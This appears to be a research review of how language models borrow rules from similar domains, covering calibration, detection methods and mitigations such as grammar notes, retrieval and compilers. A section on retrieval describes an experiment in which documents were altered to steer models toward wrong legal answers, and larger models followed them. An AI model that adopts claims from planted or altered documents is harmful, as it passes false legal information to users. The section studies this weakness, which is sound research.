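Agreement can still be a useful signal. In *Place Matters*, Curran and colleagues turned 100 posts from a legal-advice forum on Reddit into short scenarios, 25 each on housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. They removed clues to the original location, then set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to answer the question, cite a provision and summarize it.

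Each model responded ten times to each scenario in each city, with the setting that makes its output vary least. The researchers kept the response that recurred word for word most often, and two lawyers compared the 900 resulting summaries with the law. They found errors in 45% of responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some errors were minor, such as citing the wrong subsection. The rates of major errors were 24%, 37% and 46%.

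Responses that a model repeated more often contained fewer errors. The rank correlation between agreement and the error rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean the error rate fell with every rise in agreement. For GPT-4o alone, it was −0.60, which was not significant at the 5% level.

The correlation of −0.89 may overstate how useful agreement is. A correlation of −0.60 across GPT-4o's 300 individual responses would have been highly statistically significant, so the researchers seem to have compared average error rates at the ten levels of agreement instead. Suppose the error rate fell by one percentage point per level, from 60% when all ten responses differed to 51% when all ten matched. The correlation would be −1, but agreement would hardly help anyone decide which answers to trust. Word-for-word matching also counts two correct summaries as disagreeing if their wording differs.

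The study also doesn't test interference errors separately. The lawyers labelled wrong summaries as minor or major, but didn't record whether they would have been right in another city. Agreement between responses could be a good guide to accuracy in general and still miss every interference error. Suppose a model gives the same response all ten times to 200 questions and gets 20 of them (10%) wrong, each time by applying another country's rule. On another 200 questions its responses vary, and it gets 120 (60%) wrong for other reasons. A lawyer who trusted only the unanimous responses would avoid 120 of the 140 errors, but the remaining 20 would all be interference errors.

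In the Sydney results, all 32 responses that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act were wrong, compared with 39% of those that cited Australia's national Fair Work Act. Comparing the wrong summaries with tenancy law in London and Los Angeles would help show whether the models had borrowed any rules from those cities.

### Confident despite knowing better

A model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly all six times it was asked. They asked the questions again with a different introduction, such as a message from a child who needed help with a school project. When the model gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely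 token's, and semantic entropy.

An error counted as certain if the model's certainty passed the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of errors passed, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. Instruction tuning made models more confident in their errors. About a fifth of the errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of those from the instruction-tuned version had a probability of 0.9 or more.

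These errors tended to recur on the same questions under two different introductions, so they weren't just random noise. For Mistral on one dataset, the overlap was 28%, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen errors. When Simhi and colleagues tried to filter out errors by certainty, the filter based on sampling let through more of them than the other two filters did.

The study supports only one part of the account of interference, that a model can be confident in a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. The questions were about isolated facts, and nobody checked whether the wrong answers came from a similar subject. The models were also small and are now old, and the researchers wrote the introductions to provoke mistakes. One introduction contained deliberate spelling errors and described a student who only needed to pass a test.

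A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), classifies errors by whether the model has the knowledge and whether it is certain. A model could make an interference error with or without the knowledge, and high confidence doesn't show which is the case.

### Confidence in recent models

Calibration varies widely among recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. The main measure was the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and random guessing with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst at 0.367, although it was among the newest.

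Some of the questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models usually gave about 25% confidence on these, so they can recognize some kinds of ignorance. But no familiar rule suggests a color for the kiosk, so the result is weak evidence that a model would notice its ignorance of R when Python's rules suggest a plausible answer.

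In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence on those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Neither this test nor *ConfidenceBench* compares similar domains, so they don't show how confident models are when the rules of two such domains differ. But if a model gives nearly every answer about 98% confidence, a user can't use that number to tell whether the model learned a rule for the domain in question or borrowed it from a similar one.

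A model can be far too confident overall and still give higher estimates to the answers that are more likely to be right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each one. On the 87 valid problems, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). It solved three of the eight problems it had rated at 80–89%, and two of the 42 it had rated at 50–59%. Predicting success on a research problem is different from judging a finished answer, but one cause of the overconfidence seems relevant to both, which is that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a complete proof.

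### Recalibrating by domain

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence without changing its answers. The simplest methods apply the same correction to every answer with a given confidence. In the invented test, the model gave 90% to every question, so such a method can at best change every 90% to 87.3%. This closes the overall gap, but confidence is still 42.3 points too high on the target questions, and on the familiar questions it goes from 2 points too low to 4.7 points too low.

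Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found much the same with real models. Two standard methods that use only the confidence score improved calibration overall, but often made it worse on questions where the model had been well calibrated. A correction based on the model's record with similar questions reduced the error where the model was overconfident or underconfident, without making calibration worse elsewhere.

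The direct way to recalibrate a model in a domain is to write questions about it, mark the model's answers and lower its confidence to match. With 100 marked answers and an accuracy of 45%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes 400 answers, or more if many of the questions test the same rule. Parts of a domain may also need separate corrections. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), models made fewer errors about cases from the federal appeals courts that cover California and New York than about those from the middle of the country, so a single correction for American law would be wrong for both groups.

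To avoid marking answers in each new domain, Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from 20 of a domain's questions without their answers, how accurate the main model would be at different levels of confidence. In one test, they tried to find a confidence cutoff above which at least 90% of answers were right. The second model succeeded for 85% of new mixtures of exam subjects, compared with 64% for a cutoff based on all subjects combined.

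The method still needs marked answers from many other domains. The researchers built 20,000 training mixtures from subjects for which they already had answers. A small language or a little-known legal system may not resemble any of the domains in the training data. Twenty questions may be enough to show that a user is working in Lua, but they don't show which of Lua's rules the model gets wrong.

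Recalibrating a whole domain also leaves the user unable to tell good answers from bad ones. In the invented test, it would lower the model's confidence to 45% on all 100 target questions. Suppose the model correctly answers 43 of the 50 questions about shared rules but only two of the 50 about divergent rules. Its confidence should then be 86% on the first group and 4% on the second. Setting those levels would require a list of the divergent rules, and anyone with that list could give the model the correct rules instead.

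## Detecting a borrowed rule

A list of the points where two domains differ would help with two tasks. Someone choosing a model could use it to measure how often the model applies Python's rules to R, by asking questions whose answers are already known. Someone who has just received an answer about R could use it to check whether that answer relies on a Python rule, usually without a correct answer to compare it with.

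### Building a test of divergent rules

The first step is to list the rules that differ between the two domains. Good sources include guides for programmers switching languages, tables comparing two countries' laws, and summaries of what an amendment changed. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a paper on testing models in many languages, offers a simple criterion for sorting a large pool of existing questions. A question depends on the region if people could ask it in several places and get different right answers because the local rules differ. This covers questions about speed limits and voting ages but not capital cities, which are fixed facts. The criterion only finds questions on which the rules could differ. Someone still has to compare the actual rules, because two countries such as Germany and Austria may have the same rule on a particular point.

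Each question on a rule that differs between the two domains needs a matching question on a rule they share, as similar as possible in length and difficulty. For example, if `x` holds 10, 20 and 30, `x[-1]` tests a rule that differs between R and Python, and `sum(x)` tests a shared one, since it gives 60 in both. The options for `x[-1]` should include both R's answer (20 and 30) and Python's answer (30). The other wrong options, such as "10 and 20" or "an error", should also be plausible.

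Asking every question about both languages shows whether the divergent questions are simply harder. These are invented results:

| Language named in the question | Shared rules right | Divergent rules right |
|---|---|---|
| R | 90% | 55% |
| Python | 94% | 91% |

Accuracy falls by 35 percentage points in R but only three in Python, so difficulty explains little of the fall in R. The model could still be guessing at the R rules that differ from Python's, so the tester also needs the interference share.

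A benchmark made mostly of shared rules would hide the problem. Let *d* be the fraction of questions on divergent rules and *a* the model's accuracy in the neighbour. A model that ignored the word "R" and answered every question as if it were about Python would score about

(1 − d) × a.

When *d* is 5% and *a* is 94%, a model that has learned nothing about R scores 89%. A model that also knew all of R's divergent rules would score at most five points more. Scoring the divergent questions separately afterwards isn't enough, because there are too few of them. A benchmark of 400 questions would have only 20 on divergent rules, and an accuracy of 55% on 20 questions has a margin of error of about 22 points.

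If a test had equal numbers of questions where the two domains' rules agree and where they diverge, the total score alone would overstate how often borrowed rules affect most users, who ask about divergent rules less than half the time. Testers should report a separate score for each kind of question.

CrossLex, the test of Chinese, Californian and German law, has features worth copying. For each legal issue, Yang and colleagues wrote at least three templates for wrong options, covering mistakes such as swapping two jurisdictions' rules, and a list of forbidden terms that would reveal the jurisdiction. But they designed only some of the cases to have different outcomes in the three jurisdictions, and they don't report results for those cases separately.

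The filter, which kept only questions that three models agreed on, is also poorly suited to measuring interference. If one model borrowed a rule and the others didn't, the filter dropped the question, so it tended to remove the questions most likely to expose borrowing. It would be better for people to check the questions without regard to how models answer them.

### The name-swap test

To check a single answer without knowing the right one, a user can ask the same question about the neighbour:

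1. Ask the question about the target, such as R, and note the answer.
2. In a new conversation, ask it again with only the name changed, here to Python.
3. Compare the two answers on the point in question, ignoring differences in wording.
4. Find out, from a source other than the model, whether the two languages' rules differ on that point.

| | Same answer for both | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
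| Rules agree | Nothing suspicious | At least one answer is wrong |
| Rules differ | At least one answer is wrong, and the target's may be borrowed | No sign of borrowing from this neighbour, but either answer may be wrong |

Software engineers call this general approach metamorphic testing. It checks whether outputs stay the same, or change predictably, when the input changes in a controlled way (*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, 2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) brought the idea to language software, with "invariance" tests for answers that should stay the same and "directional expectation" tests for answers that should change. A name swap can serve as either kind of test, depending on whether the rules differ.

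Suppose a model says that `x[-1]` returns 30 in both R and Python. R's documentation shows that the two languages have different rules for negative indexes, so at least one answer must be wrong. The user looks up R's rule and finds that the model applied Python's rule to R.

A user who skipped the last step would get many false alarms. For example, the model gives the same answer, 60, for `sum(x)` in both languages, and both answers are correct. Less often, the model applies R's rule to Python and answers "20 and 30" for both languages. This is a false alarm for R, because the R answer is correct.

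The test can also miss errors. If the model says that `x[-1]` causes an error in R and returns 30 in Python, the answer has changed but is still wrong for R. The test can also fail if the user picks the wrong neighbour. If the model gives Python's answer, 30, for R, a user who swapped R for JavaScript would see the answer change to `undefined` and might conclude that the model hadn't borrowed anything.

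A hypothetical example shows how much the list of divergent rules matters. A model answers 1,000 questions about R, 900 on rules that R shares with Python and 100 on rules that differ, and it borrows Python's rule in 30 answers. When the questions are asked again with "Python" in place of "R", the model repeats those 30 answers, 880 of its answers on shared rules, and two more where it wrongly applies R's rule to Python. Flagging every unchanged answer produces 912 warnings, of which about 3% are correct. Flagging only unchanged answers on divergent rules, using a complete list of those rules, produces 32 warnings, of which 30 are correct. If the list covers only 60% of the divergent rules, the test will catch about 18 of the 30 borrowed answers.

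For `x[-1]`, looking up the answer is easier than looking up whether the rules differ and then running a swap. A swap can be more useful when the user already knows that the rules differ or has many answers to check. A lawyer, for example, may know that German and Californian law treat teenagers' contracts differently without knowing how German law treats a particular purchase. A company with thousands of answers can have software run the swaps, then send the suspicious answers to an expert.

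Asking the model whether the rules differ is less reliable. It may work if the model has learned R's rule but tends to use Python's, whereas a model that never learned R's rule can't compare the two.

Changing only the place name in a legal question takes some care, because a currency or an agency can also identify the country. *Place Matters* compared only places whose laws are written in English, so that translation couldn't affect the results. It named cities because local rules decide some questions, such as those about planning and traffic.

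Another way to find out whether a model is ignoring a word is to delete it. In 2024 work on overshadowing, Zhang and colleagues removed words from a prompt one at a time and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. If deleting "R" makes almost no difference, the model is probably giving its default answer. The user doesn't have to guess which neighbouring domain the rule came from, but the test still gives false alarms when both domains share the rule.

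The method had mixed results. On small models, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 42% to 84%. With Llama 2 7B on artificial data, it scored 69% to 82%. The model's average error rate was 81%, and if the detector's test had the same rate, flagging every answer as an error would have scored about 90%.

### Why close neighbours are hard to spot

A system could instead flag any question that doesn't resemble the model's training data. Researchers call this **out-of-distribution (OOD) detection**, and much of the early work used images. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) describes two tasks for a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of 100 kinds of things, such as fish, flowers and vehicles. One is to detect photographs of house numbers, which are very different from the training pictures.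 The other is to detect pictures from CIFAR-10, which are much more similar because they also show animals and vehicles.

The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. At the time, the best methods scored close to 99% on the house numbers and about 85% on CIFAR-10.

Many detectors use the **Mahalanobis distance**. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, *z*. For familiar inputs of one class, these numbers have an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The squared distance is

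d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the numbers vary independently, the calculation takes how many standard deviations each number is from its average, squares these values, and adds them up. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

Ren, Fort and colleagues found in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) that features common to both sets of data obscure the few that differ. As an invented example, suppose a network describes code with 100 independent numbers, and R differs from Python in only one of them, by three standard deviations. Python code has an average squared distance of 100 from the Python mean, with a standard deviation of about 14, while R code averages 109. Because this difference is smaller than the ordinary variation, the detector would give a piece of R a larger distance than a piece of Python only about two times in three.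 Poems that differed by the same amount in 50 of the numbers would average 550, and the detector would almost never miss one.

Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

d²(relative) = d²(nearest class) − d²(all training data together).

Features that don't distinguish the classes contribute about the same to both terms of the relative distance, so they cancel out. In a simulation with only one useful feature, removing their effect raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%. In a text task, detecting requests outside a system's known categories, the AUROC rose from 75% to 92%. After further training on the known categories, the original and relative distances both scored about 98%. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, even the relative distance reached only 72%.

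Nearby cases can still be detected. Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 score from 85% to 96% with a network that had first trained on a much larger collection of images, and to 98.7% by also giving it one example of each unfamiliar class. The researchers scored about 96% when they tried the task themselves. In an image test in *MahaVar* (2026), one version of the Mahalanobis method scored 88% and 90% on two nearby sets and between 90% and 95% on four distant ones.

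Text from a distant domain is also easier to detect than text from a similar one. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) reports almost perfect detection of distant text with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. *Text Meets Topology* (2025) points out that machine learning papers are harder to tell from theory papers than from music papers, because machine learning and theory share terminology.

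Even a perfect detector of a change in domain would be of limited use against borrowed rules. It could identify a question as being about R and not Python, but the user has already said so. It also couldn't show that `x[-1]` works differently in the two languages while `sum(x)` works the same, because both are R questions and their distance from Python doesn't reveal which rule differs. At best, a large distance would indicate that the model knows little about the subject.

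Recent methods apply the same mathematics to the model's answers. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures each token's distance from good answers and averages the results. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a relative version that also measures the distance from general text and subtracts it, so that an answer doesn't look suspicious merely because its words are rare. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) treats each choice of the next token as a classification and reports strong results on reasoning tasks from a single answer. These methods are designed to detect wrong answers of every kind. Borrowed answers may be hard to detect because they closely resemble the many correct answers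 about the neighbouring domain.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. No published study seems to have tested one on rules borrowed from a similar domain. The closest evidence is in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which separates errors that follow a strong association from those that don't. For example, a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association, since Obama lived there for years, while a model that invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about is not.

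The researchers gave two models 12,293 unfinished statements based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. To classify each error, they blocked information about the person or thing in the prompt from reaching the end of the prompt, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than they did for the average correct answer, the researchers counted the error as associated. The table gives AUROC scores for Llama 3 8B. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

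| Information the detector used | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes were good at detecting errors that didn't come from a learned association, but poor at detecting those that did. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. This suggests that interference errors will be hard to detect this way, because a model that applies Python's rule to R is recalling something it has learned.

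Interference errors only partly resemble associated errors. Associated errors were most common for popular subjects, whereas interference errors should be most common for subjects the model has read little about. If a model ignores the words "In R", blocking them would barely change its predictions, so this method would count the error as unassociated if "R" were the subject. It might count the same error as associated if `x[-1]` were the subject. It's therefore unclear how well a probe would detect the error.

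Probes can also learn features that merely correlate with what they are meant to detect. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined a benchmark with three tasks. In one of them, turning structured data into text, 86% of Llama 2 7B's responses contained hallucinations, compared with about half in the other two. Flagging every response from that task gave an AUROC of 0.71, almost as good as a leading detector's 0.73 to 0.75. A basic probe scored 0.80 on the benchmark it was trained for but only 0.51 on another dataset.

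If a model makes more errors about R than about Python, a probe for borrowed rules could score well just by recognizing R. A fair test would use only R questions, covering both rules that R shares with Python and rules that differ, and would keep some of the rules out of the probe's training.

Other results suggest that a model's internal activity adds modestly to what can be learned from its prompt and output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added internal activity to a detector based on the model's output, which raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, a difference within the noise. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness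 in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a method based on the model's confidence beat a probe outside the domain the probe was trained on.

Training a probe on the kind of error it is meant to detect may help a little. *HACK* trained probes on confident errors about facts the model had learned, and these probes beat general methods by 1% to 5%. A probe trained on known interference errors might also beat a general one, but someone would first have to collect those errors by testing the model on cases where the two domains' rules differ.

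### Checking against something outside the model

A compiler applies the actual rules of a language, regardless of what the model has learned. External checkers like compilers avoid the main weakness of confidence scores and probes, but each covers only part of an answer.

| Checker | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Syntax or names that don't exist in the target language | Code that is valid in both languages but has different meanings |
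| Test suite | Wrong results for the inputs it tries | Wrong results for other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Statute database | Articles that don't exist or weren't in force | Real articles that don't apply, or that the model has misread |
| Drug database | Uses or doses that don't match the named drug | A correct description of the wrong drug |

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) shows that compilers and test suites can miss faulty code. When models wrote changes to open-source projects, compilers rejected the changes that used undeclared names. Other faulty changes could pass the projects' test suites because the relevant tests were missing, so the researchers inspected 212 changes by hand.

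Having the model write the missing tests is of limited help. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models solve Python problems and kept only wrong solutions that ran without crashing and passed at least half of the reference tests, so the faults were mostly hard to notice. Tests that the models wrote before any code detected 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests they wrote after the faulty code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the difference.

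A model that has seen faulty code may write tests that treat the faulty behavior as correct. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), when models wrote tests from buggy code, 3.8% of the tests confirmed the bug and 3.0% exposed it. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models received inputs that triggered the faults and a description of what the code should do.

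None of these studies looked specifically at borrowed rules. Running code may catch a borrowed rule more easily than a misunderstanding of the task. Suppose a model applies Python's rule about zero to the shop's stock check in Lua, and writes a test that expects "sold out" for a count of zero. Lua runs the test, so the model's mistaken belief doesn't affect the result: the program prints "in stock" and the test fails. The error would go undetected only if no test tried zero, or if the model copied the expected result from the program's output.

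A legal answer can't be tested by running it, as code can. A statute database can show that an article exists and was in force on a certain date, but most of the wrong citations in the Taiwanese test were to real articles and would pass that check. Yang and colleagues' citation score is stricter, but it needs a list of approved authorities, which few questions outside a benchmark have. A model can also cite the right German article and still interpret "in writing" as California law does.

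Checking a drug database would catch a false claim that hydroxyzine treats high blood pressure, but not a transcription error that changed the drug's name before the model saw it. Only information about the patient, such as the diagnosis, could reveal that error.

Every checker also needs to be set to the domain the work is for. If a model maintaining a Python 2 program tests its code in Python 3, a division that will give the wrong result in Python 2 may pass the test. Similarly, a legal assistant that chooses which country's statutes to search can choose a neighbouring country's, and the search will then return statutes that match the borrowed rule.

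## What reduces the error

A model may apply Python's rule to R because it never learned R's rule, because it learned R's rule but still tends to apply Python's, or because it learned the rule without linking it to R. These causes need different remedies, but most users can't tell which cause is responsible. So it makes sense to change the prompt first, which is easiest, and to try tools and further training if that fails.

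### Naming the domain and its differences

Naming the domain takes almost no effort, and if the question doesn't name one, the system can ask. But a name, or even a reminder like the one in Huang and colleagues' Chinese law experiment, helps only if the model has learned the rule and connected it with the domain.

A list of differences, with entries such as "In R, a negative index leaves that value out", can address all three causes.

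The best test of such lists used Tulu, a language spoken by more than two million people on the coast of Karnataka, in southern India. Little Tulu is online, and models have read far more Kannada, a related language from the same region. The word for "I" is *yān* in Tulu and *naanu* in Kannada. In *Making Large Language Models Speak Tulu*, Devadiga and Chopra (2026) built up a prompt in stages and tested it on three models, all now superseded. They counted a response as contaminated if it contained any of 50 common Kannada words.

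| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to answer in Tulu | 75% | 80% | 82% |
| With grammar notes | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| With grammar notes and prohibited words | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Full prompt, with examples and a self-check | 5% | 7% | 6% |

Each prohibition named a Kannada word and the Tulu word to use instead. Devadiga and Chopra report that the prohibitions cut contamination by 12 to 18 percentage points. In their tables, adding the prohibitions to the grammar notes lowered contamination by 18 to 20 points, and removing them from the full prompt raised it by 13 to 16. Both effects were similar in all three models.

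The grammar notes had already given the Tulu word for "I", *yān*, but responses still used the Kannada word, *naanu*. A lack of information can't explain that, so the model probably had a stronger tendency to produce the Kannada word.

The contamination measure is biased in favor of the prohibitions, because the researchers counted the same words that the prompt prohibited. A model could avoid all 50 and still use other Kannada words. However, three native speakers also rated the vocabulary without knowing which prompt had produced each response. Their average rating rose from 1.7 out of 5 for the basic prompt to 4.4 for the full one, so the improvement probably extends beyond the prohibited words.

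The effect of the grammar notes varied more across models. Removing them from the full prompt lowered grammatical accuracy by 25 points for Gemini and 24 for GPT-4o, but only 8 for Llama. Llama scored 70% without the notes, about ten points more than the other two, so it had less to gain from them.

Devadiga and Chopra then gave Gemini deliberately wrong notes, which swapped two noun endings, reversed gender agreement and misstated verb forms. Its grammatical accuracy fell from 85% with correct notes to 38%. If Gemini had already known Tulu grammar and the notes had only reminded it to use Tulu, wrong notes should have done much less harm. Gemini scored 60% with no notes, so roughly 25 points of the drop come from losing the correct rules and 22 from following wrong ones.

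The control is good evidence that the notes shape the answers. It can't show that the correct notes produce good Tulu, because the software that marked the answers used the same rules as the notes. The native speakers' ratings are better evidence of that, and their average for grammar rose from 2.1 to 4.3. The control also doesn't show whether Gemini falls back on Kannada grammar when it has no notes, because the wrong rules weren't Kannada rules.

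A prompt's script can also lead a model to answer in the wrong language. Tulu speakers often use the Kannada script, and when prompts in that script asked Gemini for Tulu, 88% of the responses were entirely in Kannada. (The paper counts 176 responses out of 200, although its design included only 50 prompts of this kind.) The researchers therefore wrote Tulu in Roman letters.

### Supplying documents and examples

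A system can also give the model documentation or sample code. This mainly helps with rules that the model never learned.

Cangjie, a programming language for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system, came out in 2024, so models have seen little of it. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CangjieBench, a set of 248 tasks that the researchers translated by hand from Python benchmarks. They gave six models a description of each task, either alone or with one of three additions: a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax, search results from its documentation, or search results from public Cangjie code. They also tested some of the models as agents, which could read the documentation, run the compiler and revise their code. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models solved.

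| Method | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 4.8 | 15.3 | 2.8 |
| Syntax summary | 50.4 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| Search results from code | 33.9 | 23.0 | 16.5 |
| Search results from documentation | 26.2 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| Agent | 66.9 | 31.9 | 19.0 or 21.4, depending on the software |

With the description alone, nearly all failures were compile errors. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories and put 84% of them under syntax from another language. One example was Python's `if x > 0:`, where Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition. The 84% may overstate borrowing, because invented syntax had no category of its own and probably ended up in the same group.

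Across the six models, the syntax summary cut these failures from about 1,190 to 280. Search results were less effective, leaving about 700 when they came from code and 750 when they came from documentation.

The searches retrieved text that resembled the task description, but a task description doesn't mention the rule the model is about to break. In one task, the model had to list every prefix of a string. The search returned documentation about lists, and the model called a function named `substring`, which Cangjie doesn't have. In another, the search returned valid but irrelevant code, and the model left out the parentheses in a `while` loop. A syntax summary avoids this problem because it goes into every prompt.

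The searches matched words, so a better index might have improved the results. Retrieving examples and documentation together can also help. In *RAR*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues found that this beat retrieving either alone by 2.8% to 26.1% in three low-resource languages, including Excel's formula language.

Examples that translate from the familiar domain to the new one can also help. In *Enhancing Code Generation for Low-Resource Languages: No Silver Bullet*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2025) showed models two Python functions translated into R or Racket. This raised the scores of every model with more than 1 billion parameters by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. A list of rules for translating Python into the target language was less reliable, and slightly lowered the score in six of 12 comparisons.

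That seems to conflict with the success of the syntax summary for Cangjie. But the models in the 2025 study were older and mostly much smaller, and may have been worse at applying abstract rules. They also knew some R and Racket already, so they had less to gain from a summary of basic syntax.

### When the documents mislead

Retrieval can make interference worse by fetching documents from the more familiar domain. Austrian and German tenancy laws share a language and many legal terms, and there is more German law to find, so a search for an Austrian tenant's question could easily return German law. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval favored frequently cited precedents over more relevant ones.

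Correct text from the familiar domain can still mislead a model. Cheng and colleagues repeated their Cangjie tests with a working Python solution in each prompt. When the prompt also included the syntax summary, adding the Python solution lowered GPT-5's score on the 164 single-function tasks from 64.0% to 44.5%. The share of its programs that compiled fell by about the same amount, so the Python code probably led the model to revert to Python syntax.

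A model may also trust a document that it should reject. Molfetta and colleagues wrote 1,127 four-option questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered with no documents, with the correct documents, and with documents that another model had altered to suggest a wrong answer. Some alterations changed dates, and others changed where a law applied or which law took priority. The prompt allowed models to disregard misleading material. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

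| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Three of these models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the altered documents must have steered them toward particular wrong answers. Altering even a fifth of the material cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% to about 36%.

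Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. The results also fit a less worrying explanation, which is that larger models are better at working out what a document implies, whether or not the document is true. The models that scored highest with the correct documents tended to score lowest with the altered ones. The models could check the documents only against their own memory, which retrieved documents are normally meant to override.

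A neighbouring country's real statute may be easier to reject than an altered one, because it usually names its country. But a search often returns a short passage without the title. A system can reduce the risk by labelling every passage with its jurisdiction and date, and by searching only the right country's law. This doesn't guarantee a correct citation. CrossLex's retrieval system identified the jurisdiction first, but improved the combined score for answers and citations only a little.

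### Letting the model run tools

Compiler error messages can help a model correct itself even if nobody predicted which rule it would borrow. They can help with all three causes, as long as the mistake produces a message. If the model has already learned the right rule, the message may be enough to make it switch. Otherwise, the model also needs documentation, because a message that `substring` doesn't exist only rules out one answer.

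*Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* (Singh, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, compared retrieval, agents, tool calling and feedback on the model's attempts. Tool calling was especially effective in low-resource languages. It helped less in high-resource ones, where agents and retrieval did better. This may be partly because models already write good Python, so tools have fewer mistakes to correct.

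The Cangjie results also suggest that the agent approach depends on a strong model. GPT-5 solved 66.9% of tasks as an agent, compared with 50.4% using the syntax summary, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder did worse as agents than with the summary. Even though the agents could run the compiler, 46% of their failures involved foreign syntax, so some must have submitted code without checking it or stopped before fixing it.

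However, agents made better use of Python than models with a single attempt did. When the agents also received a Python solution, GPT-5's score rose from 66.9% to 77.0%, and two of the other three agents improved too. An agent can take the structure of the solution from Python and correct the syntax later.

Agents also use a lot of tokens. On the single-function tasks, GPT-5 used about 392,000 tokens per task as an agent and solved 84.8%. Ten separate attempts with the syntax summary used about 46,000 tokens and produced at least one correct program for 96.3% of the tasks, but a programmer would need tests to find a correct program among the ten.

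Tools are less useful against silent errors. Running `x[-1]` on a small example in R returns 20 and 30, but this exposes the error only if the model compares the result with what it predicted. A model that has high confidence in Python's rule may not run this check.

### Blocking invalid output

Software can also stop a model from breaking a language's grammar by ruling out invalid tokens at each step. This helps most when the model has learned the right rule but is more likely to follow a similar language's, because blocking the wrong token leaves the right one available. If the model never learned the right rule, the token it picks instead may also be wrong.

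A grammar can't rule out every invalid program. For example, Qwen2.5 7B often used an operation called `torch.aten.softmax` in MLIR, a language that compilers use internally. The code was grammatical, but the operation didn't exist.

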